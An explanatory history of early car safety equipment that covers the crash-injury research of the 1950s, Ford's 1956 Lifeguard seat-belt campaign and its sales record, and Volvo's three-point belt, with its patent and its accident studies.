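# Volvo, Mercedes and other carmakers that adopted safety equipment before the law required it

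## Why did most carmakers leave safety equipment out of their cars in the 1950s?

Safety equipment in cars includes devices that help a driver avoid a crash, such as anti-lock brakes, and devices that protect people during one, such as seat belts and airbags. Most new cars now have both kinds, and many countries require them by law. A few early adopters offered or fitted such equipment years before the law required it and before most of their rivals did. Ford promoted belts and padded dashboards in 1956, and the Swedish firm Volvo introduced a belt over both chest and hips in 1959. General Motors and then Mercedes-Benz sold cars with airbags, and Mercedes-Benz also introduced anti-lock brakes.

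In the mid-1950s hardly any American car had a seat belt, although researchers and doctors had by then built a good case that belts would prevent many road deaths. Crashes killed about 38,000 people in the United States in 1954 and injured 1.5 million, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history of the early belt written for the US Department of Transportation.

### The second collision

When a car hits a wall and stops, the people inside keep moving at the car's original speed until they strike the steering wheel, the dashboard or the windscreen. This later impact, called the second collision, does most of the harm.

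The harm a crash does to a passenger depends on the distance over which his body stops. Something that slows evenly from speed *v* to rest over a distance *d* has a deceleration of *v*² ÷ 2*d*. If a car hits a wall at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and its front end crumples by 0.6 metres, the deceleration is 13.9² ÷ 1.2, about 161 metres per second squared, which is 16 times the acceleration of gravity (16 g). An unbelted passenger does not slow down with the car. By the time he reaches the dashboard, the car has stopped or nearly stopped, and he has only the give of the metal and of his own body, say 0.05 metres, in which to stop. His deceleration is 13.9² ÷ 0.1, or about 197 g. For a 75-kilogram adult, that is a force equal to the weight of almost 15 tonnes, compared with about 1.2 tonnes at 16 g.

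In *Prevention and Reduction of Injuries in Traffic Collisions* (1953), William Harper, a consulting physicist in Pasadena, described a car that stops from 30 miles per hour in two feet. The car decelerates at 15 g, but its occupant stops in two inches and decelerates at 176 g. Harper recommended that occupants "strap on" the car like a suit of armour. A snug belt ties the body to the seat, so the body slows with the car over roughly the same distance. Slack in the belt wastes some of that distance and increases the force on the body.

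Harper admitted that the belts of the day had limits. They crossed only the lap, so in a head-on crash the upper body still swung forward from the hips, and a tall person's head could hit the instrument panel. The aircraft belts he recommended for cars were rated at 10 g, though some held up to 15 g, slightly less than the load in the example above. He thought full protection also required a shoulder harness and a helmet, and had little hope that motorists would put up with either.

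### DeHaven and the Cornell research

Before the 1940s, people who worked on road safety thought almost entirely about preventing accidents. Hugh DeHaven, an American engineer, asked why some people survived them. As a trainee pilot in the First World War, he had survived a mid-air collision that killed the other airman. In 1942 he published a study of eight people who had survived long falls. Guru Madhavan's book *Applied Minds*, excerpted on Scroll.in, describes one of them, a woman who jumped from a seventh-floor window and broke through a pine-board roof at about 40 miles per hour. She survived because the boards gave way and slowed her more gradually.

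DeHaven used such cases to develop an idea he called packaging. A box for fragile goods "should not open up and spill its contents", collapse on them, or let them rattle about inside. DeHaven thought that a car should meet the same conditions, and that the cars of his day failed them because their passengers rode like "fragile, valuable objects loose inside a container". By this reasoning, a car needs doors that stay shut, a passenger space that keeps its shape, padded surfaces and belts.

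Hugh DeHaven founded the Crash Injury Research project, which dealt with aircraft, at Cornell University's medical centre in 1942 and directed it until 1954, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Hugh DeHaven*. Gangloff (2013), in *Safety in accidents*, credits him with helping to make the study of crash injuries a legitimate science. A sister project for cars, Automotive Crash Injury Research, followed in 1953, and its method was new for cars. Police officers in selected counties of Indiana, Maryland and North Carolina filled out detailed forms on the wrecks, doctors recorded the injuries, and the researchers matched the two sets of records. Their first report, in December 1954, ranked ejection from the car as the leading cause of injury. According to Ronan, ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury.

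Tourin's *Ejection and Automobile Fatalities* later made a more careful estimate from a larger Cornell sample of 3,261 cars and their 7,337 occupants. Among people thrown out of the car, 12.1 per cent died, compared with 2.5 per cent of those who stayed inside. This five-to-one ratio overstates the danger of ejection itself, because violent crashes both open doors and kill people. Tourin therefore took the death rate of those who stayed inside, separately for each seat and each of five grades of crash severity, and applied it to the people who had gone out through the doors. He estimated that 53 of them would have died had they stayed inside, but 121 did die, a little over twice as many. Keeping everyone inside would therefore have prevented 68 of the 268 deaths in the sample, about a quarter. These estimates may be somewhat high, because the five grades are coarse and the worst crashes within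 each grade probably ejected the most people.

### What people believed about belts

The Cornell results contradicted most motorists' belief that being "thrown clear" of a wreck saved lives. Garrett acknowledges in *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Door Locks on Pre-1956 and Post-1955 Automobiles* that such escapes did happen, but calls them the exception. People who believed they were safer being thrown clear would have considered a seat belt worse than useless, because it would hold them in the wreck.

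People also feared that a belted driver would burn or drown before he could free himself. The Cornell project found fire in 0.2 per cent of the injury-producing crashes and submersion in 0.3 per cent. Harper's reply to the fear of fire was that a belted driver was more likely to still be conscious, and so to climb out.

He also answered the objections that belts were a nuisance, uncomfortable and needed only at high speed. He timed the fastening at 10 to 15 seconds and the release at one. Cornell's studies allowed about four inches of movement at the hips, and people died when a spin threw them from cars going at 15 to 20 miles per hour. He conceded that unused belts made a car's interior messy. The complaint that belts stained fabric also had some basis. When the American testing organisation Consumers Union rubbed 39 brands of belt against sample fabrics in 1956, every brand left some stain.

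Some in the industry also had technical doubts about seat belts. In 1955 a committee of the Automobile Manufacturers Association, chaired by General Motors' safety engineer Howard Gandelot, concluded that belts were "not essential for safe driving" and might injure their wearers. Gandelot cited experiments at Ohio State University in which researchers strapped drugged dogs into a cage, dropped it and found damage to the heart and other organs. The researchers had used window-washers' belts across the dogs' stomachs, so the experiments had little bearing on a belt across a person's hips. In Cornell's records of aircraft crashes, injuries from belts were "so rare as to be practically non-existent", according to one of its engineers. Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the committee's report, and the association never released it.

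### Option, standard equipment, mandate

A safety feature can reach buyers in three ways. As an option, the carmaker fits it only if the buyer pays extra. As standard equipment, it comes with every car of the model, and its cost is included in the price. Under a mandate, the law requires every new car to have the feature or pass a test. American seat belts went through all three. Ford sold them as an option in 1956, for $9 according to *Buckling Up*, an account by The Henry Ford museum. They became standard in the mid-1960s. The Henry Ford's *Protecting Pet Passengers with Sleepypod* records that they came in every car sold in the country after Congress passed a safety act in 1966.

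Offering seat belts as an option costs a carmaker little, while making them standard adds their cost to every car, including those whose buyers don't want them. Ronan puts that cost at about $5 a belt, or $25 for a car with five. But when belts are optional, the buyer has to think of them, ask for them and pay on the spot, and in 1956 a dealer charged $10 to $12 just to install a pair.

Nash Motors, one of the smaller American carmakers, put seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949. A year later, it found about 1,000 in use, a result that other firms cited for years. George Romney, who by 1957 ran the company that had absorbed Nash, told Congress that customers had wanted the belts taken out. The Time magazine story *The Belts Have Fastened* says customers cut them out themselves with razor blades.

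Sources disagree on whether these buyers had chosen the belts. *Time* calls the Nash belts standard equipment, while MotorCities National Heritage Area, a Michigan heritage body, calls them a factory option. Curbside Classic's *Vintage Brochure*, an enthusiast's article, may reconcile the two accounts. It says the belts came with the optional reclining front seats and that Nash's literature did not promote them. If so, most of the 40,000 had paid for a reclining seat that happened to include a belt, and it is not surprising that they ignored the belt. Their behavior is little evidence of what people would have done if someone had explained what the belts were for, which nobody had yet tried on any scale.

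### Why a seller may leave out a feature worth having

Several obstacles kept most carmakers from fitting seat belts in the 1950s. Without them, one would expect some carmaker to sell belts at a profit if a belt was worth more to a buyer than it cost to make.

Buyers could try a radio in the showroom, but they had no way to judge how well a seat belt would hold in a crash. Consumers Union put 39 brands through tests devised by the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, and 26 failed. Buckles broke, stitching tore and floor brackets ruptured. The failures included belts that dealers sold as options on Chevrolets, Pontiacs, Studebakers and Packards, so a carmaker's name did not guarantee a good belt. When buyers can't tell good belts from bad ones, the maker of a good belt cannot easily charge more for it. A common standard would have helped, but the manufacturers' association opposed an early attempt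 to write one because, it said, the Society of Automotive Engineers was already working on the subject. In 1953 Harper described a stalemate in which manufacturers did nothing because the public made no demand, and the public made no demand because it did not know what to ask for. He imagined a customer asking how many g the seats would withstand, and doubted that any salesman could answer.

Carmakers could have used advertising to teach buyers about safety equipment, but explaining a seat belt meant mentioning crashes. Preston Tucker, who launched an unusually safety-minded car in 1948, left belts out of it. Indie Auto's *Why the safety-focused Tucker didn't have seat belts* (2021) quotes Steve Lehto's biography, which says Tucker's marketing department persuaded him that belts would imply the car was unsafe. An airline executive had told him much the same about putting parachutes under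 passengers' seats. General Motors held this view more firmly than anyone. One critic whom Ronan quotes said GM believed driving had to look like "the most fun of anything in the world". The worry made some sense for GM, which was the largest firm in the market and stood to lose the most if talk of death put people off cars in general.

Carmakers had some reason to leave out seat belts, which protect only the people who fasten them. In Californian accident data from around 1960, Garrett reports, about 3 per cent of 54,000 cars had belts, and only about a third of the people who had one available were wearing it. Stronger door locks, which American makers introduced in 1956, worked without any effort from drivers beyond shutting the door, and would not have alarmed customers. Among cars in injury crashes, those with the new locks had about a third fewer door openings and 40 per cent fewer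 ejections. The firms were therefore not opposed to safety equipment as such, but they were slowest to adopt the kinds that people had to see, understand and use.

The remaining obstacle is that some of a feature's benefit may go to people who never bought the car. Economists call this an external benefit, as opposed to the private benefit the buyer receives. A seat belt's benefit is mostly private, because it protects the buyer or his family. Harper's example of an external benefit was removing the radiator ornament. Accident investigators had long known that ornaments, door handles and ventilator scoops caused serious injuries to pedestrians, and the ornaments on newer cars were deadlier than the old ones. A smooth bonnet would have protected pedestrians but not the buyer, who may well have liked the ornament.

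If buyers undervalue belts because they misunderstand them, then information, a trusted standard or a patient sales effort could in principle create a market. But information gives a self-interested motorist no reason to pay for equipment that protects strangers, so a law is the more obvious answer there. Belts can also protect other people, because they hold drivers at the controls after a first impact. Harper knew of a bus whose driver lost control in a minor collision; eight people died, and he thought that a belt on the driver would have saved them. Crash injuries also cost third parties money. They were the leading cause of admission to US Air Force hospitals, which is why the Air Force paid for crash research, and by 1955 at least one insurer was taking 10 per cent off the premium of a policyholder who installed two or more belts.

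## Did Ford's 1956 campaign show that safety does not sell?

Ford made the first large attempt to explain seat belts to the public and sell them in large numbers. It built the advertising for its 1956 models partly around safety, but changed course within months. Carmakers cited the episode for years as proof that "safety doesn't sell", a phrase Eastman (1984) used as a chapter title in *Styling vs. Safety*. The sales records do not support that conclusion. Belts sold faster than Ford could supply them, and Ford's market share held up.

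### The Lifeguard package

Ford called the equipment Lifeguard Design, and three parts of it were standard on every Ford. The steering wheel's hub sat several inches below the rim, so the wheel gave way slowly under a driver thrown against it. The door latches had steel plates that kept them from springing open in a crash, and the rear-view mirror had a plastic backing that held broken glass together.

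Ford offered seat belts, and padding for the dashboard and sun visors, as options at cost. Ronan gives retail prices of $16 for the padding and $25 for padding with belts. Chuck Gardiner's website *1956 Ford & Meteor Brochures Facts Stats Archives* lists $18 for the padding and $27 for padding with two front belts. In both sources, the belts added $9. Curbside Classic treats $9 as the price per seat, which fits Ronan's figure of about $30 for a front pair with installation.

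Making belts standard would have been a much larger financial risk. At about $25 a car, belts for the 1.5 million cars Ford expected to sell would have cost $37.5 million. Ford's whole advertising budget that year, after a 30 per cent increase, was $21.8 million.

### Haynes, McNamara and General Motors

Alex Haynes, Ford's safety engineer, had worked in aviation for eight years before joining the company in 1945. In 1951 he and his colleague Fletcher Platt began studying the forces a crash exerts on the body, as Cornell researchers were also doing. In 1955 Ford compared 81 cars that had belts with 81 that did not, matched by make, weight, year and the type and speed of the impact. Injuries of any degree were about 60 per cent less frequent with belts. The sample was small, but Cornell researchers later gave the same figure for belts in the 1956 Fords.

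Haynes's main supporter was Robert McNamara, who took over the Ford Division in 1955 and later became US Secretary of Defense. When older executives told him that any mention of accidents would hurt sales, McNamara cited the Cornell reports and warned that the government would step in if the industry did not act. He also had a commercial motive, because the rival make Chevrolet had restyled its cars for 1956, while Ford had barely changed its own and needed something else to promote. But he seems to have meant what he said about safety. According to Time's *Action in the E Ring*, he forbade his staff to attend or support motor racing at a time when rivals were competing on horsepower.

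GM's engineers believed that safety meant preventing accidents, and that this was a job for driving instructors, the police and road builders. Charles Chayne, the engineering vice-president, said of seat belts, "They just define where you will fold under pressure". When Haynes sent John Moore, the director of the Cornell project, to ask the big carmakers for money, Chrysler matched Ford's grant at once. Chayne refused, and so did GM's president and honorary chairman when Moore appealed to them. Ford and Chrysler paid $600,000 between 1955 and 1957, half of the project's budget. Gandelot, GM's safety engineer, did not accept the finding that crashes threw people out of cars, and suggested that many of these people had opened the door and fled.

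Ford ran its first safety advertisements as full newspaper pages on 18 September 1955, days before the new cars reached showrooms. It spent a third of the year's advertising budget, about $7 million, on the safety theme. Moore introduced the cars on national television, and another broadcast showed a crane lifting a car by a seat belt. Dealers received brochures that showed wrecked Fords beside wrecked Chevrolets. The gentler pamphlet on belts, which Curbside Classic reproduces, promised that belts would stop passengers sliding across the seat in corners and avoided the subject of injury.

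McNamara had less success inside the company. He had seat belts put in the Ford Division's fleet of about a thousand cars, but hardly any executives wore them. When he fastened his own on a trip to Dallas, the company's driver asked him, "What's the matter, don't you trust my driving?"

### The remark about Chevrolet

Invention & Technology's *The Outsider*, a profile of Robert McNamara, tells the usual story of the campaign's failure. In this version, Chevrolet outsold Ford by 67,000 cars in 1955 and by 190,000 in 1956, and Henry Ford II, the head of the company, complained to a reporter, "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." The museum note to The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* draws the same moral but leaves out the quotation.

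It is uncertain where the remark first appeared. The profile was written about half a century after the campaign and doesn't identify the reporter, the publication or the date. The line does not appear in Ronan's history or in the chapter on the campaign in *The Influence of Ralph Nader's Book, Unsafe at Any Speed*, Gringhuis's 1969 master's thesis in advertising. Both men were examining the claim that safety does not sell, so they would probably have included such a remark from the head of the company if they had known of it. Henry Ford II may still have said it, but an undated quotation is poor evidence of what he thought in 1956, and even a dated one would not explain why Chevrolet was ahead.

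### How many buyers ordered belts

Ford announced in November 1956 that one in seven of that year's buyers had ordered seat belts. Ronan repeats this figure but also gives a lower one, 11.2 per cent, from a 1972 Harvard dissertation by Paul Halpern. The difference is about 45,000 of Ford's 1,468,730 customers, and Ronan does not explain it. Some makers fitted belts at the factory and others left it to dealers, so one count may include dealer installations that the other omits. The higher figure comes from a press release by a company defending its record, so I would use the lower one, which supports the same conclusion.

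Ronan estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of buyers across the industry took belts. Excluding Ford, where 11 per cent did, the figure is roughly 3 to 6 per cent, so Ford's customers were two to four times as likely to order belts as other new-car buyers that year. Advertising may not account for all of the difference, because GM had said it would not offer belts and relented only in late autumn 1955, after Ford's campaign had begun.

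Orders may also understate what people wanted. McNamara told a House subcommittee in the summer of 1956 that the buckle makers, who had worked mainly for the aircraft industry, were used to supplying about 50 a month. Ford asked them for 1,000 a day, and its dealers ran short.

Ford claimed that no option in its history had caught on so fast. That was true of the padding, which 45 per cent of buyers ordered (43 per cent in Curbside Classic's account). In their first years on sale, automatic transmission had reached 25 per cent, tinted glass 6 per cent and power steering 4 per cent. Belts did better than tinted glass and power steering but worse than automatic transmission, which cost far more. But none of the earlier options had such a campaign behind it, and Ford supplied the belts at cost, so it earned little directly from their popularity.

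### Did the campaign cost Ford sales?

Estimates of Chevrolet's lead over Ford vary. Michiganais' *Ford Lifeguard Design ad campaign* puts the 1955 gap at about 250,000 cars, against Invention & Technology's 67,000, and concludes that Ford narrowed it in 1956. Carmakers rarely disclosed their total sales, so writers have relied on new-car registrations, but Ford and Chevrolet accused each other of registering unsold cars. Production figures are more reliable. Between the 1955 and 1956 model years, output fell by 3 per cent at Ford, 8 per cent at Chevrolet, 18 per cent at Plymouth and 22 per cent at Buick.

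Ronan's table of new-car registrations is also evidence against a collapse. It covers whole companies, so Ford's figures include Mercury and Lincoln, and GM's include all its makes.

| Share of new cars registered (%) | 1954 | 1955 | 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 50.7 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Ford | 30.9 | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| Chrysler | 12.9 | 16.8 | 15.5 |

Ford's market share rose slightly in the year of the campaign but was lower than in 1954. Ronan considers the 1954 share inflated, because Ford had picked up a large part of the many customers Chrysler had lost. He also argues that Ford's sales fell no faster than the industry's, by 25.5 per cent against 26.6. Both figures are doubtful, since his totals for industry production imply a fall of only about 15 per cent.

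Ford defended the campaign in a March 1966 summary of survey research, which Gringhuis quotes. Within a few months, 55 per cent of car owners associated the safety features with Ford, and a third thought it the safest of the three low-priced makes. The Ford car had held its share almost exactly, while Chevrolet's gain of 2.8 points roughly matched a loss of 2.7 points at Buick, Oldsmobile and Pontiac. Ford concluded that the programme had succeeded "by every means of measurement", but it had an interest in saying so because Congress was considering safety laws at the time.

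Gringhuis did not accept this. He argued that buyers compared a Ford with a Chevrolet, and Chevrolet had pulled ahead. He also doubted surveys such as the one at the Chicago Automobile Show, where 31 per cent of people who wanted a Ford gave safety as their main reason. John Crawford, an advertising professor whom an agency had sent to a car show that year, told Gringhuis that visitors kicked tyres, admired the styling and hardly mentioned safety. But when researchers in white coats stopped them in the lobby and asked what mattered most about the new cars, he said, people remembered the safety features. McNamara later released a questionnaire in which 14 per cent of people who had bought a 1956 Ford named safety as their most important motive, less than half the share at the Chicago show.

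Gringhuis concluded that Ford had emphasized the wrong thing, since people cared about safety but cared more about styling and power. It is impossible to tell from the sales figures whether he was right, because too much else changed that year to know how many Fords would have sold without the advertising. Chevrolet had its new styling and a popular V8 engine, introduced the year before. Ford raised the power of its standard V8 from 162 to 200 horsepower, and its advertisements gave about as much space to styling and performance as to safety. Rivals also began to claim safety. Pontiac advertised "The Greatest Go" together with the greatest safety, and Chevrolet described horsepower as a safety feature.

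The timing gives some support to the claim that safety did not sell. In February 1956 Ford had about 27 per cent of the market and GM had 53.5. By the end of the model year, after Ford had dropped the safety theme, Ford had about 28.5 per cent and GM about 51. But in the same year Lee Iacocca, a young regional sales manager who later became Ford's president, devised "56 for 56", an offer that let buyers pay 20 per cent down and $56 a month. Ford took it nationwide, and it could explain the recovery as easily as the new advertisements could.

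One model year can still rule out the strongest version of the claim, that talking about crashes drives buyers away. Millions of people saw Ford do so and did not desert it, and a sizeable minority of buyers paid extra for belts. It is harder to tell whether safety won Ford any customers. Some Ford officials believed that the campaign had sold 200,000 more cars than expected in a bad year, but that figure depends on the accuracy of their forecast.

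### Why Ford changed its advertising

Ford's sales held up well against Chevrolet's until late December 1955, when GM surged ahead. In late January, Ford's top management ordered the public relations department to play down safety, and in March the company began running advertisements that emphasized styling and performance. By late summer its advertisements no longer mentioned safety.

Ford's executives gave falling sales as the reason. Ronan also reports an explanation from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the industry in the 1960s. According to Nader, a GM executive telephoned Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to object to the campaign, and others appealed to senior Ford men who had once worked for GM, including the chairman, Ernest Breech. They complained that Ford was frightening people away from cars in general. Ronan presents this as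 fact in places, but his sources for it are Nader and other critics of the industry. Both explanations could be true, since executives who had disliked the idea from the start would have found a bad January a convenient time to end it.

Ford kept offering its safety equipment, including seat belts, after it stopped advertising it. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* disputes the common report that Ford discontinued the package after one year, and traces the name and its features through at least the 1959 models. Michiganais follows the optional parts to 1960. Ronan agrees that Ford kept the package in 1957, but says Ford added nothing new to it.

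Ronan thinks this reversal delayed the general adoption of belts by ten years and led to 200,000 deaths. Ford had estimated that belts in every vehicle would save 20,000 people a year, and Ronan multiplied that by ten. His figure assumes that all cars would have had belts from 1956 and that people would have worn them. But at the height of Ford's campaign, about six in seven of its buyers did not order belts, and in the Californian accident data most people who had a belt were not wearing it.

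## What was new in Volvo's three-point belt, and how well did it work?

Harper complained that the belts of the early 1950s held the hips but let the head and chest swing forward. Swedish engineers began by restraining the chest instead, and Volvo's 1959 belt held both the chest and the hips. Other people had already joined a lap strap to a chest strap, and Volvo Cars now calls its belt "not the first but the modern seatbelt". Nils Bohlin, the Volvo engineer who designed it, changed where the two straps met and how they were fixed to the car.

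### The power company's belt

The Swedish work started at Vattenfall, the State Power Board, which was building about a dozen large power plants after the war and kept statistics on staff injuries. Between 1953 and 1954 its travel accidents rose sharply. According to Vattenfall's own history, it had about 1,500 company vehicles and its staff travelled in some 15,000. It suggested seat belts to the manufacturers that supplied its vehicles, but they thought belts would frighten motorists, as Tucker's marketing department had. Vattenfall was also dissatisfied with the belts already on sale, so in 1956 it gave the job of developing a better one to a small team led by two of its engineers, Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman.

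The two men followed American research, wrote a list of requirements, and used a crane to drop cars with dummies inside. They preferred a single strap to a pilot's full harness because it was simpler. Their first version ran across the chest and under both arms. As Bohlin recounts in *Refinements of Restraint System Design* (1981), they soon moved the outer fixing point above the shoulder and lowered the inner one to make the belt more comfortable, particularly for women. The result was the diagonal belt, which had no strap over the hips and was the most common belt in Sweden and much of Europe until the mid-1960s.

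In April 1958 the Swedish road authority published a test for seat belts. A cart carrying a seat and a 132-pound dummy ran into a barrier at 25 miles per hour and stopped within three inches. If the cart slowed evenly, it decelerated at about 84 g, five times the deceleration of a car whose front crumples by 0.6 metres at 50 km/h. The first belts approved, that August, were two diagonal belts, including Volvo's, and two harnesses with double shoulder straps.

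Volvo owed its interest in belts to Stig Lindgren, chief surgeon at Falun, who advised Vattenfall's vehicle safety group. Lindgren knew Gunnar Engellau, who became head of Volvo in 1956, and suggested belts to him. Engellau took up the idea enthusiastically. Volvo built anchor points into its car bodies and sold the diagonal belt as an accessory from 1956 or 1957 (Bohlin gives both dates). In 1958 it made the belt standard in the front seats of its sports models.

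Volvo also began to investigate accidents involving its cars. The diagonal belt did fairly well in most of them, but it had two faults that Volvo would not accept. The wearer could be thrown out if a door burst open, and Tourin's figures suggest that being thrown out roughly doubled the risk of death. The belt also left the hips free, so in a frontal crash the wearer could slide forward under it, which engineers call submarining.

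### Where the straps meet

Bohlin had joined the Saab aircraft company in 1942 and worked there on ejection seats and pilots' belts. Volvo hired him in 1958. It applied for a Swedish patent on 29 August of that year, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an article by the German patent office (DPMA). Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a short biography, says he spent about a year on the design. He had at most eight months at Volvo to develop the central idea before the filing, though he may have worked on the details into 1959.

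Some belts already combined a chest strap with a hip strap. In *Safety belt*, the American version of his patent, Bohlin objected that they passed much of the load on the chest to the seat's backrest. Even in a slow collision, the backrest could bend forward or the seat could tear loose, carrying the wearer with it. These belts also pulled downwards and compressed the spine.

His own belt was fixed to the car at three points and did not depend on the seat:

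1. The strap starts at a mounting on the car's body, level with the wearer's shoulder and behind it, on the door side.
2. It crosses the chest and runs down to a mounting on the floor on the other side of the seat, where it passes through a metal hoop on a plate that latches to the mounting.
3. From the hoop the same strap crosses the hips to a second floor mounting, on the door side.

The two parts of the strap form a V with its point low beside the seat, and no metal rests against the body. The strap slides through the hoop, so one adjustment tightens both parts. The hoop and latch are one piece, so the wearer can fasten and release the whole belt with one hand.

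The low, fixed point also protects the abdomen. In a frontal crash the chest pushes forward against the diagonal strap, which pulls upwards at its lower end. Bohlin's belt anchors that end to the floor, so the junction stays put and the lap strap stays on the pelvis, one of the strongest parts of the body. If the junction can rise, it pulls the lap strap over the top of the hip bones and into the belly, where the strap presses on the internal organs with much of the force needed to stop the lower body.

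### The Y-type belt

In the Y-type belt, the chest and lap straps met higher up, on a separate strap that ran down to the floor, so the junction could rise. Hugh DeHaven, the founder of the Cornell crash research, and Roger Griswold applied for a patent on a belt of this type in 1951 and received it in 1955. They deserve credit for combining lap and shoulder restraint before Volvo did, but the position of the junction makes their belt behave differently in a crash, although a reader's letter in a Connecticut newspaper, The Day's *Three-point safety belt a local invention* (2019), calls it "the same belt system in use today".

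Swedish firms were also working on three-point belts before Bohlin. Saab tried an experimental three-point harness for racing in 1956, and the belt manufacturer Klippan, then called Ottoson, applied for a patent on a form of the Y-type in 1957. Vattenfall worked on a three-point belt too. *The seat belt* (Andréasson and Bäckström, 2000) reports that when Vattenfall's engineers began to develop the diagonal belt in that direction in 1959, the company decided it had done enough and left the rest to industry. Vattenfall's history describes Volvo's belt as based on Vattenfall's research. Bohlin agreed that Odelgard and Weman had laid the foundation, but he applied for his patent before Vattenfall's last stage of work.

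The Y-type became a common three-point belt as the diagonal belt went out of use. Bohlin thought manufacturers chose it because it was easier to install and market. Another drawback was that wearers could make a good belt dangerous by moving the buckle to a higher, more comfortable position. Several researchers reported frequent and serious abdominal injuries from three-point belts, and Bohlin blamed the Y-type for all of them. By 1981 he estimated that Volvo had investigated some 50,000 accidents, about half involving belt wearers, and had found very few abdominal injuries from its own belt, all minor.

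Bohlin was defending his own design, and his claim that the Y-type was "entirely" to blame is hard to verify. *The Value of Safety Belts*, a medical review (Hodson-Walker, 1970), reported that belts of all kinds caused abdominal injuries in only about 0.5 per cent of cases, so the difference between the two types affected a small share of wearers. Better evidence for the V-type comes from people who had no stake in Volvo's success. Klippan, which had its own Y-type to sell, switched to Volvo's layout in 1964. Swedish rules of 1966 required straps to keep their position under load, which in practice excluded the Y-type.

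### What the patent covered

Bohlin's first patent claim covers a chest strap and a hip strap that form a continuous sling, with one mounting at shoulder height and one on the floor on each side of the seat. A detachable connection holds the junction of the two straps to one of the floor mountings, so that the hip strap stays across the hips during a sudden stop. His second claim adds that the sling is a single length of strap that slides through the connection. He could not claim the combination of a chest strap and a hip strap, because his own text described it as existing practice. He also wrote that fixing the top of the chest strap to the car's body was already known.

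According to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, even this narrower invention was not certain to get a patent, because another type of three-point belt already existed and the office was unsure whether Volvo's was unique. The article does not name the other belt, which may have been Klippan's or the one by Griswold and DeHaven that the American patent lists among earlier work. The limits of the patent's claims matter to the popular story that Volvo gave the three-point belt to the world, because Volvo could only give away what its patent covered.

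### Which cars had the belt

In 1959 Volvo made the belt standard in the front seats of the PV544 and the Amazon. The German patent office dates the first of these cars to 1958, but Bohlin and the Swedish patent office both give 1959. According to Vattenfall's history, all Volvos had the belt from that year. Bohlin writes in one paper that it was standard only in the Scandinavian market, and in another that it was standard only in Sweden and some other markets. Volvo made it standard in the United States in 1963. The company offered belts for the rear seats in 1964 and made them standard in certain markets in 1967. Swedish law first required front belts in cars of the 1969 model year.

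### The study of 28,000 accidents

Eight years after the belt's introduction, Volvo published *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases* (Bohlin, 1967), which compared belted and unbelted people in the front seats of cars that had crashed in Sweden. Almost all the cars were one of two Volvo models. Of the 37,511 people in the study, only 26 per cent, or just under 10,000, wore belts, and the rest were the comparison group. Some popular accounts wrongly say that all of them wore belts.

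The belt reduced injuries by between 0 and 90 per cent, depending on the speed of the accident and the type of injury. Unbelted people died at every speed, while no belted person died in an accident below 60 miles per hour. No belted person was thrown out of a car, so the belt had fixed the problem that Volvo's investigators had found with the diagonal belt. The belts caused some slight injuries, mostly bruises and single cracked ribs.

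*Value of Belts* (1968), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, gives the counts behind these results. Of 2,445 people killed or injured, 360 wore belts. Belt wearers accounted for 73 of the 496 serious injuries and 3 of the 51 deaths, and according to the report, the three who died wore their belts too loose. The report's total of 42,813 people is about 5,300 higher than the front-seat total, probably because it includes rear passengers without belts.

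If so, about 9,750 belted people suffered 360 deaths and injuries, a rate of 3.7 per cent, and about 33,060 unbelted people suffered 2,085, a rate of 6.3 per cent. The belted rate was roughly 40 per cent lower. If 26 per cent of all 42,813 wore belts, the reduction is about 50 per cent, the figure given in Motorway America's *Volvo — 40 years in the service of safety*, a reprint of a company press release. At the unbelted death rate, the expected number of deaths among belt wearers is between 14 and 17, but only three died. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few deaths, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

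Lemelson-MIT's biography of Bohlin reports a cut of "as much as 75 percent" and says his paper claimed the belt had already saved thousands of lives. His sample had only 51 deaths, so it could not have shown this directly. The highest reduction he reported was 90 per cent, for particular speeds or injuries.

### A carmaker studying its own cars

Volvo collected the cases through its dealers. It insured each new car in Sweden against accident damage for five years, and a case entered the study when the owner brought the damaged car in for repair. According to Asberg (1973), *A Statistical Traffic Accident Analysis*, Volvo's follow-up, the conditions were the same in both studies. In the follow-up, Volvo employees at the dealers measured the damage and interviewed the owners. This gave Volvo a record of ordinary accidents that would not have appeared in police files, in nearly identical cars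 with identical belts. However, Volvo was selling the belt and also gathered and analysed all the evidence. Cars wrecked beyond repair may have been less likely to reach a dealer, and owners may have remembered their speed poorly.

People also chose whether to wear the belt. Older people wore it more often, and if they drove more cautiously, their crashes would have been milder with or without it. But people also wore belts more often on country roads (32 per cent) than in towns (24 per cent), so wearers would have been in faster crashes. Comparing people at similar speeds removes some of this bias, but only to the extent that the recorded speeds were accurate.

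Volvo had a commercial interest in a good result, and Volvo (1999) described the report as "a strong lobbying tool", particularly in the United States. But Volvo's later studies lowered the estimate. Asberg found that 17.4 per cent of 528 belted drivers were injured, compared with 25.5 per cent of 887 unbelted drivers. The reduction was 32 per cent for drivers and 36 per cent for front passengers. He attributed the lower estimate partly to more severe accidents and partly to stricter recording, since the new study counted strains and scratches that owners might not have mentioned in 1967.

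In *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt*, Bohlin (1977) used about 5,000 later cases to estimate that the belt reduced injuries of any kind by 24 per cent and serious or worse injuries by 68 per cent. The belt often made a grave injury slight, so it looks less effective in studies that count minor injuries. It also did little in most side impacts.

### Was it better than a simpler belt?

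All of these studies compared Volvo's belt with no belt. The best independent evidence on whether it was better than a lap belt or a diagonal belt comes from the Netherlands, where drivers used all three kinds in similar numbers. *Lap belts and three-point belts* (1975), by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, analysed about 22,000 drivers who had been in accidents between 1968 and 1971.

| Drivers (%) | No belt | Lap | Diagonal | Three-point |
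|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninjured | 63.5 | 65.9 | 65.4 | 68.2 |
| Light or moderate injury | 29.1 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 28.2 |
| Severe or dangerous injury | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Life-threatening or fatal injury | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
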